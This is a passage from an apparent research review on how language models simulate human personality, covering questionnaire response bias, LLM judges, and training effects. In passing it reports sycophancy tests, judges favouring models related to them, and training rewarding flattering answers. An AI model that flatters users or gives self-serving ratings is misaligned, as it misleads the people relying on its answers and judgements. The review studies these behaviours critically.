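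Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each fill in the BFI-2, a 60-statement personality questionnaire, as 100 different characters. People's answers fall into five groups that match the five traits it measures, but none of the models' answers do. When each trait was divided into three facets, human answers scored .90 on a fit index for which .95 is acceptable, while GPT-4's scored at most .55.

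*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human data often fail such tests too. Sühr's own results support the objection, because with a simpler structure of one factor per trait, people scored .79 and GPT-4 scored .78. The character descriptions were also thin. One was of a vegan with a marketing job who did yoga and meditated, and nothing in it would make answers about trust and temper separate into two traits.

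### Yes-saying and the balance of a questionnaire

A more specific complaint concerns agree bias, which raises a trait score on positively keyed statements and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones. Sühr and colleagues recode the reverse-keyed answers in the usual way, so that a 5 becomes a 1, then calculate

agree bias = average score on positively keyed statements − average recoded score on reverse-keyed statements

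A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who answers 5 to every item scores 5 − 1 = 4. Without the recoding, the difference between the averages would measure the trait instead. The average in a sample of about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not significantly unusual, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

The effect on a trait score depends on the mix of positively and negatively keyed statements. Sühr and colleagues used a 50-statement questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP). Six of its ten agreeableness statements are positively keyed, and eight of its ten emotional stability statements point towards neuroticism. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) presents a 120-statement inventory with a very different mix.

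Suppose a character has a true score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, on both traits, but adds 0.75 to every answer. Its positively keyed answers then average 3.75, and its reverse-keyed answers average 2.25 after recoding, which gives an agree bias of 1.5.

| Questionnaire | Agreeableness statements (positive, reverse) | Agreeableness score | Neuroticism statements (positive, reverse) | Neuroticism score |
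|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-statement IPIP | 6, 4 | 3.15 | 8, 2 | 3.45 |
| Johnson's 120 statements | 7, 17 | 2.69 | 17, 7 | 3.31 |
| BFI-2 | 6, 6 | 3.00 | 6, 6 | 3.00 |

The same character is slightly too agreeable on the first questionnaire, not agreeable enough on the second and unremarkable on the third. Johnson knew the inventory was unbalanced and accepted this, partly because there was little convincing evidence that response biases matter much in people. That was reasonable for human respondents.

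A respondent who tends to say no gets the opposite errors and would look kind and calm on Johnson's inventory. This may have affected the scores of the very agreeable and calm characters in Bai and colleagues' study. The study probably used Johnson's inventory, since its questionnaire was the same length and also included "Dislike myself". But a no-saying bias of 0.75 would raise agreeableness by only 0.31 points and lower neuroticism by the same amount.

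Models may well tend to answer "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. For example, Braun asked whether a clause was valid or void, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards "no", regardless of what it implies.

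On a slightly different reading of the counts, the models seem biased against whichever option the question proposes. GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions, but endorsed it only 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed, where "no" is the endorsement. The other four models also endorsed the option less often in both of these forms than in the neutral one. However, the neutral form always named that option first, so a preference for the first option would produce the same drop.

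Scales without reverse-keyed questions are the most vulnerable to these biases, and they include the PHQ-9, which supplies some of the best evidence for exaggerated distress. All nine of its questions ask about symptoms, so a tendency to choose higher numbers raises the total. In *The Average Patient*, the models' median totals exceeded the midpoints of the standard ranges by a nearly constant 4 to 5 points, or about half a point per question, except in the top range, where the maximum score limited the excess.

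A response bias would add such a constant, and would also explain why the simulated patients so rarely answered "not at all". A few reverse-keyed questions, such as how often the patient slept well, would help distinguish response bias from real exaggeration.

### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, make the sceptics' case on a much larger scale. They gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with open weights and ten commercial, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models had no persona and saw each statement in a new conversation. The paper compares their answers with those of 20,993 people.

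Their method treats each answer as a mixture of trait and bias. For a respondent with trait level θ and bias b, on a scale with midpoint m, the average raw answers to positively keyed statements (P) and reverse-keyed statements (R) are

P = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (P − R)/2 and b = (P + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, b is half of Sühr's agree bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has P = R = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its b is 1. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every statement.

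If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high P have a low R, so the correlation ρ between the two is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, P and R rise together and ρ is positive. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

| | ρ in people | ρ in models | Share from bias in people | Share from bias in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 | 16% | 81% |
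| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 | 9% | 84% |

Across all five traits, bias explained 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. The bias ran in both directions, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy causes it. Larger open-weight models were slightly less biased than small ones, but the difference was not significant. Across 14 scales and tasks, the average bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for commercial models, and 0.09 for the average person.

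Response bias can also make answers look consistent. When almost all the statements on a scale pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between .85 and .96, but on balanced scales the consistency almost vanished. This weakens any argument that infers over-regularisation from a high alpha. However, response bias doesn't easily explain the high alpha that Wang and colleagues found, because GPT-4 played all of their characters, and a bias that is the same for every character adds nothing to the correlations between characters' answers. It could explain that alpha only if GPT-4 agreed with statements more readily when playing some characters than others.

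The 81% for agreeableness is a share of the variance between models, so it cannot reflect a mean shift common to all of them. If every model had a true agreeableness of 4.3 and they differed only in bias, the share would be 100%, even though every model would be too agreeable.

In this panel, though, the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which for agreeableness is below the usual human average. But many of these models were small, and GPT-4 also scored close to the middle when it saw one statement at a time. GPT-4's likable answers to batches of statements held up when Salecha and colleagues checked for agree bias.

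Meyer and colleagues also didn't test personas, which change the answers a great deal. In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues had Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 answer as an assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher and several people with psychiatric conditions. Differences in trait profile between personas explained 26% of the variance in scores, while the model family explained 1%. A fixed response bias can't make the same model placid when it plays a monk and highly neurotic when it plays a depressed patient. Tosato and colleagues note that the clinical characters often scored beyond typical human ranges, but so do many depressed people.

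Repeating a test also does not show whether its scores reflect the model or the instrument. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models' profiles contain stable information about which model is answering, more so within a language than across languages. The response biases Meyer found were stable too, so they may be part of what makes a profile recognisable.

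### Word counts, classifiers and human raters

Free text has no rating scale, so researchers have to convert it into a score. The simplest way is to count words in categories such as anger or anxiety, usually with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). Researchers developed and tested such methods on people's essays, blogs and social media posts. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and describes the links to personality as typically modest and variable across traits and platforms.

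Neuroticism was only weakly linked to negative emotion words in the student essays that Sourati and colleagues used, so a writer who uses twice as many of these words as another may be no more neurotic. A simple count also ignores negation, so "I'm not angry, just worried about the delay" counts as two negative emotion words, and a model that often names feelings this way will look distressed.

Trained classifiers learn from texts with personality labels, often Facebook or Reddit posts. Many of these labels only distinguish high from low. A classifier trained on them estimates the probability that a writer is above the cut-off, which is easy to mistake for the strength of the trait. A character who is mildly but clearly anxious could score close to 1, while a much more anxious real person who writes about football could score 0.5. Classifiers can also score unfamiliar kinds of text incorrectly,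 which may be why the polite request in the jersey dispute scored high for anger.

Human raters, who seem the natural standard, are least dependable on agreeableness. Johnson compared 160 people's questionnaire scores with ratings by acquaintances. The correlation was .52 for neuroticism and .29 for agreeableness, the lowest of the five traits, and Johnson notes that agreeableness typically has the lowest correlation in such studies. Strangers who read a few messages have much less information than acquaintances do.

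Raters may also see what they expect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A rater who knows that a chatbot was told to be anxious may find anxiety in an ordinary question about opening hours.

### How far LLM judges agree with people

Most recent studies of simulated personality use an LLM judge, and researchers often validate the judge on text that models wrote to display a trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), three human experts rated 200 such responses, and GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated with theirs at .91 on average. That correlation is high, but the researchers chose the responses to cover the whole range of trait expression, which raises correlations. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level or slope. If a judge's ratings were always twice as far from the middle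 of the scale as the experts' ratings, the two sets would correlate perfectly, but the judge would double every slope.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports agreement in points instead. The judge's Big Five ratings were within one point of a human annotator's in 88% of 50 cases, and identical in 62%. Two raters who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so the 88% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The annotator was also one of the paper's authors.

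Human and LLM raters seem to agree least about behaviour close to agreeableness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared their ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation was .60 for guardedness but .14 for deference, even though the researchers had selected samples with a wide spread of scores. Human and LLM ratings agreed much better when averaged for each model.

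Some evidence suggests that judges use more of the scale than people do, which would make any slope look steeper. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that when its judge scored social bias low, people scored it higher on average, and when the judge scored it high, people scored it slightly lower. But the paper averaged the human ratings at each level of the judge's score. Such averages fall closer to the middle whenever two sets of ratings correlate imperfectly, so this pattern could appear even if the judge doesn't exaggerate.

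### Judges tested on real interviews

A better check is to give the judge text from real people whose scores are known. Zhu and colleagues did this in an October 2026 study of 518 American adults, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. Participants talked about events in their lives in interviews and filled in a ten-statement Big Five questionnaire. GPT-5 mini estimated each person's five traits from the interview transcript on a scale from 1 to 5.

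The study gives the size of GPT-5 mini's errors but not their direction. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier study of the same interviews by three of the same researchers, is the best guide to the direction. It used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model as judges.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini's correlation with self-reports | GPT-5 mini's average error, in points | Earlier judges' scores compared with self-reports |
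|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .07 | Over 1.4 | Far too many high scores |
| Conscientiousness | .16 | Over 1.4 | Far too many high scores |
| Neuroticism | −.03 | At least 0.7 | Fairly close |
| Extraversion | −.09 | At least 0.7 | Too few low scores |
| Openness | −.03 | Under 0.7 | Fairly close |

GPT-5 mini's error on agreeableness was 1.4 points. Giving every interviewee the average score would have produced an error of only about 0.9, since their scores had a standard deviation of 1.13. GPT-5 mini's ratings must therefore have been systematically too high or too low. If they erred in the same direction as the earlier judges' ratings, GPT-5 mini would rate even a perfect simulation of these people as much too agreeable.

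The questionnaires rated only about 100 people as highly agreeable, and the earlier judges rated nearly 300 more that way. Neuroticism ratings were more accurate for the group as a whole, but GPT-5 mini's ratings had a correlation of about zero, so they did not identify which interviewees were neurotic.

The questionnaire may explain some of the judges' seeming overestimation of agreeableness. The interviewees averaged only 2.63 on the trait, about a point below the human average reported alongside GPT-5's default profile. The questionnaire was also crude, with two statements per trait. If it understated the interviewees' agreeableness, the judges' errors were smaller than they appear in the table.

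Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews greatly improved its estimates for the rest, which then correlated with self-reports at .63 for agreeableness and about .41 for neuroticism. The transcripts may therefore contain information that an untrained judge misses. But they came from five studies with different questions, and a fine-tuned model could do well simply by recognising, for example, that a speaker is a firefighter and predicting a typical firefighter's score.

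The errors were very different on another kind of text. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4o rate 2,347 students from essays in which they wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the students' own neuroticism scores averaged −0.011 and GPT-4o's estimates averaged 0.375, which is about 1.5 points too high when converted to a five-point scale. Its estimates of agreeableness were about 0.2 points too low. On Twitter messages, GPT-4o overstated neuroticism by about 0.9 points and got average agreeableness right.

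GPT-4o may have mistaken the worries that fill such essays for a lasting trait. Whatever the reason, the judge's error depends on the kind of text, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every later score. If a model had written those 2,347 essays, the same ratings would have looked like strong evidence of affective exaggeration.

### When the judge and the characters share their training

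Scoring human and simulated texts with the same judge removes errors that affect both equally, but not a preference for text written by models. If the simulating model and the judge learned from similar data and feedback, they may have learned the same stereotype of how an anxious person talks. The judge would then give higher scores to simulated texts that fit the stereotype than to texts by real anxious people, who fit it less closely. This would make the simulated slope look too steep, and the judge's confidence would be mistaken for accuracy.

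The evidence for this comes from other tasks. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models that are less accurate than they are, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias averaged 8.9% when the judge and the model that produced the data belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they did not. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work done with Claude models 0.16 points higher.

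Taking the judge from another company is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) did this by having Gemini rate text from an OpenAI model. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes, and listed shared training as one of several possible reasons.

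Nagao and colleagues checked their Gemini judge against OpenAI's o3-mini and found moderate to strong agreement. They point out that this agreement does not make the scores equivalent to human judgements. The two models could also agree because they share the same stereotype.

Researchers should separately test what characters report about themselves, how they write, and what they choose. Response bias distorts self-reports, the rater's habits distort ratings of the writing, and the rules of the task can distort choices. If all three differ from human data in the same direction, a single flaw is unlikely to explain it. A single score that combined wording and choices would also have hidden that Claude's characters wrote angry messages but never walked away.

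### What response bias cannot explain

The sceptics' argument is strong when applied to questionnaires but much weaker when applied to behaviour. Response bias is a preference for one end of a scale or for a particular labelled option, and open dialogue has no scales or labelled options. When agreeable characters got worse deals over the basketball jersey, their scores came from the terms of the settlement, not from a judge's rating of their personality.

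Behavioural tasks can also be affected by response bias. Meyer and colleagues found the same dependence on the direction of the questions in tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model may prefer "B" regardless of which lottery it labels. In a negotiation, the equivalent would be a habit of accepting any offer. This could make all of a model's characters too accommodating, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the agreeable ones did worse than the disagreeable ones. The apology weights in that experiment might explain the difference, but they are a flaw in the task's design rather than a form of response bias.

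The reply is weaker for emotion, because an anger score always depends on a rater. Whether a character walks away from a dispute does not depend on a rater, but Gemini's characters walked away much more often than people did, and Claude's less often. This behaviour is therefore poor evidence that models in general express too much negative emotion.

### A comparison that would answer the sceptic

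A convincing study would start with people whose traits are known from a balanced questionnaire and ratings from several acquaintances. Each person would answer questions about themselves, write messages in a realistic dispute and make choices with consequences. A model would then play each person in the same tasks, with the same instructions and length limits. Human raters would score all the messages without knowing which came from a model, and any LLM judge would first have to reproduce the raters' scores for the human-written messages.

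The researchers should report the error at each trait level instead of one average, and group people by their questionnaire scores rather than the ratings being tested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two independent groups, they would need about 64 people in each, so five trait levels would require about 320 people and as many simulations. A separate estimate for the most neurotic 5% would require screening nearly 1,300 people to find 64.

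Part of this design already exists for questionnaires about work. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers with the employees' own. On their measure of similarity to human data, the best language model scored 0.81. They also scored two benchmarks that studies of personality could copy: the real answers of the same 100 people (0.89) and a statistical model fitted to other respondents without using a language model (0.82).

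Their results also suggest that blinding raters will be difficult. A simple classifier could tell every model's questionnaires from human ones almost perfectly, and experienced readers may learn to recognise simulated messages too. Raters should therefore guess the source of each message after scoring it. If simulated people still seem too agreeable or too distressed in the messages that raters took for human, the raters' expectations about chatbots can't be the reason.

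## What causes the overstatement: training, stereotypes or thin prompts

The remedy for a biased simulation depends on the cause. If training makes simulated people too agreeable, only the developer can fix the problem at its source. If a one-line prompt makes an anxious simulated customer panic about a parcel, the researcher can write a better prompt.

### Four explanations and what they predict

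The most familiar explanation is the reward used in training. The people who compare a model's answers probably prefer warm, cheerful ones to cold or gloomy ones, and a model trained on their preferences may write warmly and cheerfully in general, even when it plays a character.

A related explanation is leakage. Training gives the model one main part to play, the helpful assistant, and some of the assistant's character may get into every other part. As a rough formula,

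expressed level = (1 − λ) × the role's level + λ × the assistant's level

where λ is the share that leaks. If λ is 0.25 and the assistant's neuroticism is 2, a character who should express 4 expresses 3.5, while a character who should express 2 doesn't change. Leakage therefore shrinks the differences between characters, which is the opposite of amplification.

Reward and leakage are hard to tell apart from trait scores alone. But leakage should also give characters qualities that don't make them more pleasant, such as expert knowledge. Some earlier results fit this. Huang's simulated users corrected claims they were supposed to believe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's characters solved every trick question, no matter how unreflective their prompts made them.

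A different kind of explanation is that models rely on the most typical picture of a trait, which makes their characters too uniform. A model learns what anxious people are like from novels, advice columns and descriptions of the trait. These mostly show anxious people being anxious, and rarely show them calmly doing something ordinary, such as buying stamps.

Finally, the prompt may be too thin. If it describes a character only as "very anxious", even a model with perfect knowledge of anxious people might overdo the anxiety, because it looks like the point of the exercise. In that case, the exaggeration should fade once the prompt supplies a job, a family and a reason for writing, whereas a longer prompt should help less if typicality is the cause.

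| Explanation | Agreeableness | Neuroticism the prompt doesn't mention | Distress the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pleasing answers | Too high in most characters | Too low | Toned down |
| Leakage from the assistant | Too high, most of all in disagreeable characters | Too low | Toned down |
| Typical picture of the trait | Too high in agreeable characters, too low in disagreeable ones | Depends on the stereotype of the person's age or job | Exaggerated |
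| Thin prompt | As for the typical picture, but fades with detail | Little effect | Exaggerated, but fades with detail |

Several of these causes could operate at once, and some would partly cancel each other out. For example, a model could learn a caricature of anxiety in pretraining, and later training to be a calm assistant could make it less extreme.

### Trait scores before and after tuning

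The most direct evidence about training comes from Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire to six small base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. Each model answered every question 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness.

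The researchers then ran a regression that used the trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a base model or a tuned one. A positive coefficient means that higher scores on the trait predict a tuned model.

| Trait | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a tuned model per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 (p < .001) | × 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 (p = .041) | × 2.1 |
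| Extraversion | −0.12 (p = .739) | × 0.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 (p = .089) | × 0.5 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 (p = .003) | × 0.3 |

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues summarise this as a rise of about half a standard deviation in agreeableness and a fall of about one standard deviation in neuroticism. These figures are best read as rough, because the coefficients measure log-odds with the other traits held constant, not the distance between two averages. The agreeableness result is also only just significant, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 1.44. The study compared only six pairs of small models, and collecting more answers from each model doesn't enlarge that sample.

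Base models answer questionnaires erratically, which could produce part of the change seen after tuning. Random answers average 3 on every trait, so a noisy model scores close to the middle of the scale whatever it has learned about people. After tuning, the answers varied about 40% less across the Big Five. If tuning had only replaced noise with ordinary human answers, agreeableness would still have risen, because people average about 3.7, but neuroticism should have stayed about the same, because people average about 3.0. Neuroticism fell instead, which is better evidence that tuning pushes models towards a flattering profile than the rise in agreeableness is.

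The flattering pattern is incomplete, since neither extraversion nor conscientiousness rose. The comparison also treats all training after the first stage as one step, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of simpler instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Those examples may also be polite and calm.

### What raters reward

If reward is the cause, the data used in preference training should favour pleasant answers. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two public datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of model answers from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback contains ratings from 0 to 10. The researchers counted an answer as preferred if it scored above the midpoint, then used a program called VADER to measure how positive its wording was.

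Preferred answers were more positive in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM. They were also closer in meaning to the prompt. This fits the reward explanation, but the test is fairly weak. Each dataset has over 100,000 answers, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The researchers also pooled answers to different prompts. Answers about a bereavement contain sadder words than answers about a recipe, and if they also get lower ratings for some other reason, preferred answers will look more positive even if nobody prefers cheerfulness. Comparing answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

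UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, so they are poor evidence of what people like, though they may show what developers train on.

The same study had eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models hold group chats in character, and compared these chats with ones between paid volunteers. The simulated chats were more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. OpenAI's o3 was the exception on one of the two human datasets, where its tone was about as positive as people's. The simulated characters also used fewer emotion words overall than people. Nobody had asked them to be anxious or angry, so this fits a low default level of neuroticism.

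Bian and colleagues connect the two findings through social desirability bias, and argue that training rewards models for being likable. They acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is correlational. To show that the ratings used in training make characters more cheerful, someone would have to train two copies of a model on ratings that differ only in how much they reward cheerfulness.

### What base models predict better

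A much larger comparison of base and tuned models uses human choices instead of trait scores. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families.

The models did not role-play in the usual sense. Each one received the transcript of a person's session up to a certain choice, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to what the person did next. Their measure is the average negative log-likelihood,

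NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response i, and N is the number of responses. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.2 adds 1.61. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are costly.

Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But it grew across Qwen generations, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

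Tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which the measure penalises. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. If tuning only made models more confident in the same answers, this accuracy would not change. It fell, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

None of this shows that tuned models are more agreeable, because NLL measures how poorly a model predicts people's responses but not the direction of its errors. Suppose people give way in half of all disputes. A model that predicts 80% is far too accommodating and one that predicts 20% is far too stubborn, but both score 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that predicts 50%. The gaps were also widest in reasoning and language tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word, which have little to do with agreeableness. And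 while the gap grew in Qwen, the default agreeableness of GPT models, as measured by questionnaires, barely changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, including bargaining and negotiation, the base models predicted people's choices better in nearly ten comparisons for every one they lost. The tuned models did better in one-shot games and in the opening round of longer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to habits such as reciprocity and retaliation, which only matter once the players have a history. The finding is compatible with excess agreeableness, because a model that expects too little retaliation would make characters who forgive too easily. But a model that expects too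 much retaliation would also predict badly.

### Why there is an assistant to leak

Leakage requires the assistant to have a character of its own. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a theory of why it has one. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and credit the underlying ideas to many earlier writers.

According to the theory, a base model learns to simulate a vast range of characters, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument requires some idea of who is speaking. Later training keeps this ability but selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character, because some kinds of people would be more likely than others to give that answer.

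The theory explains how preference training could change a model's personality scores without any training on personality questionnaires. A kind and even-tempered person would write the thousands of patient, courteous answers used in training. If training on those answers leads the model to portray the Assistant as such a person, the Assistant should also deny that it starts arguments or worries a lot. Applying the theory to the Big Five in this way is an inference that Marks and colleagues do not test.

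There is evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Base models have the same axis, where it seems to represent people of that kind. But the Assistant isn't always calm. Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult code, although this doesn't improve their performance.

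The existence of an Assistant doesn't by itself explain why a simulated landlord should resemble it, since a model that can play many characters should be able to play a landlord. The best evidence of leakage from the Assistant in *The Persona Selection Model* comes from an experiment in which the model has to continue a user's message. The user promises to flip a coin and, depending on the result, ask for help with either a harmless probability problem or a mass poisoning. The message breaks off just before the result.

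In one version, heads led to the harmless task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted over 50 variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

The model was writing the user's words, yet the Assistant's preferences affected them, and only after tuning. Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation "persona leakage". They also consider that the model itself may have acquired the preferences, or that it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The experiment concerns an extreme choice between tasks, so it is far from showing that the Assistant's warmth affects how the model plays a landlord.

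Shah and colleagues found that most models agreed with users less when playing a persona, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of leakage.

### Pushing a simulated user away from the assistant

Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for the assistant inside a model that plays users, in a study from September 2026, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. Their main model was Qwen 3.5 9B. They built the vector as follows:

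1. They selected 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 types.
2. The model wrote two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. Another model, GPT 5 Mini, removed the reflections that did not fit their role.
3. They recorded the activations, the numbers inside the network, as the model started each reflection. They subtracted the assistant's activations from the user's and averaged the differences.

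Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove the topic and leave the role. The result is a direction, v. To steer the model, the researchers add a push in that direction to the activations h at one layer of the network:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

With α at 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the activation itself.

Steering had a large effect on style. The model wrote requests for 100 tasks without being told to sound like a user, and an LLM judge rated how closely they resembled real requests on a scale of 1 to 5. At the layer where steering worked well, the score rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05 and produced long, orderly messages.

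Steering also made simulated users more likely to give up. The researchers took 735 real conversations of eight turns each and asked the model, after every turn, whether the user would leave. With steering, it predicted an early departure in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. But all the real users had stayed until the eighth turn, so this isn't clearly an improvement. The model predicted the right turn in at most 5.9% of conversations, and at the strongest setting it often predicted that users would leave after the first.

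Jeong and colleagues also compared the vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most of these directions pointed away from the user, most strongly "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". Two of those three traits are close to agreeableness, which gives the leakage explanation some support. But "deferential" and "patient" pointed slightly towards the user, so the vector isn't simply the opposite of agreeableness.

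The most revealing test had the model play a struggling maths student.

| Share of the student's messages with | Real students | Simulated, no steering | Simulated, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| Misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| A clarification question | 37% | 75% | 73% |

Without steering, the simulated student expressed slightly more doubt than real students and asked twice as many questions, but it almost never misunderstood anything. Steering raised misunderstanding close to the human level, but it raised doubt and mistakes far above that level. When the prompt described an individual student, strong steering also made the simulation less like that student.

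The study supports the narrow causal claim that activity along this vector affects how user-like the model's text is, because steering is an intervention and it worked in both directions. But the researchers didn't test a base model, so the experiment can't show that tuning created the bias. It also didn't measure agreeableness or neuroticism. Steering makes messages shorter, blunter and more doubtful, but it could do this without removing whatever made the original messages too polite.

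### Persona prompts that change answers more than behaviour

The evidence so far concerns what models do by default, but *The Personality Illusion* also tested prompts that name a trait. The researchers described an agreeable character to 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four other large ones, using lists of adjectives in three formats.

The prompts had a very strong effect on the models' questionnaire answers. Self-reported agreeableness predicted whether a model had received the agreeable persona, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4. The researchers also measured sycophancy, using moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. The model first answered alone, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the score was how often it switched to the user's side. The coefficients for sycophancy were only −0.05 to 0.32, and not all were significant. A self-control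 persona likewise changed questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game.

Without a persona, models' own trait scores were no better at predicting their behaviour. Across five tasks, about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were significant, and only 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, which is close to chance. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that tuning and persona prompts mainly change how models describe themselves.

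This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. A list of adjectives such as "kind" and "trusting" nearly supplies the answers to a questionnaire about kindness and trust, while in a moral dilemma the model has to infer what a kind person would do. A kind person wouldn't necessarily abandon a moral position because a stranger disagreed. Shah and colleagues asked characters to respond to opinions they had not yet judged, and found a clear link between agreeableness and agreement in most of their models. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference.

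Even in people, Big Five traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers. They tested 11 models, some newer than those in the first study, and asked about intentions for the exact task, such as how carefully the model meant to play a card game. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people (r = .40, leaving out a test of implicit bias). Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, but the runs in that comparison differed only in randomness and the wording of the system prompt, so personality varied too little to predict much from.

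In separate conversations, stated intentions no longer predicted sycophancy, and personas made the self-reports steadier without making behaviour match them. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites related work in which the story around a task explained several times more of models' behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that persisted when the story changed came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. Unlike "agreeable", the description "gives way when someone raises their voice" specifies what a model should do about a refund.

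If this is right, a thin prompt exaggerates the trait wherever the character can express it in words, but barely changes choices that the adjective doesn't obviously cover. Claude's characters in the jersey disputes would fit this pattern, because they wrote angry messages but never walked away, although their prompts were not designed to test it.

### How well each explanation fits

Reward is the best explanation for the agreeable, calm characters that models produce by default. Tuning increases both traits, as this explanation predicts, and preferred answers are more positive. Leakage probably contributes too, since reward alone doesn't explain characters who know too much. But no study has varied the reward and measured the effect on characters, so the causal link is still an inference.

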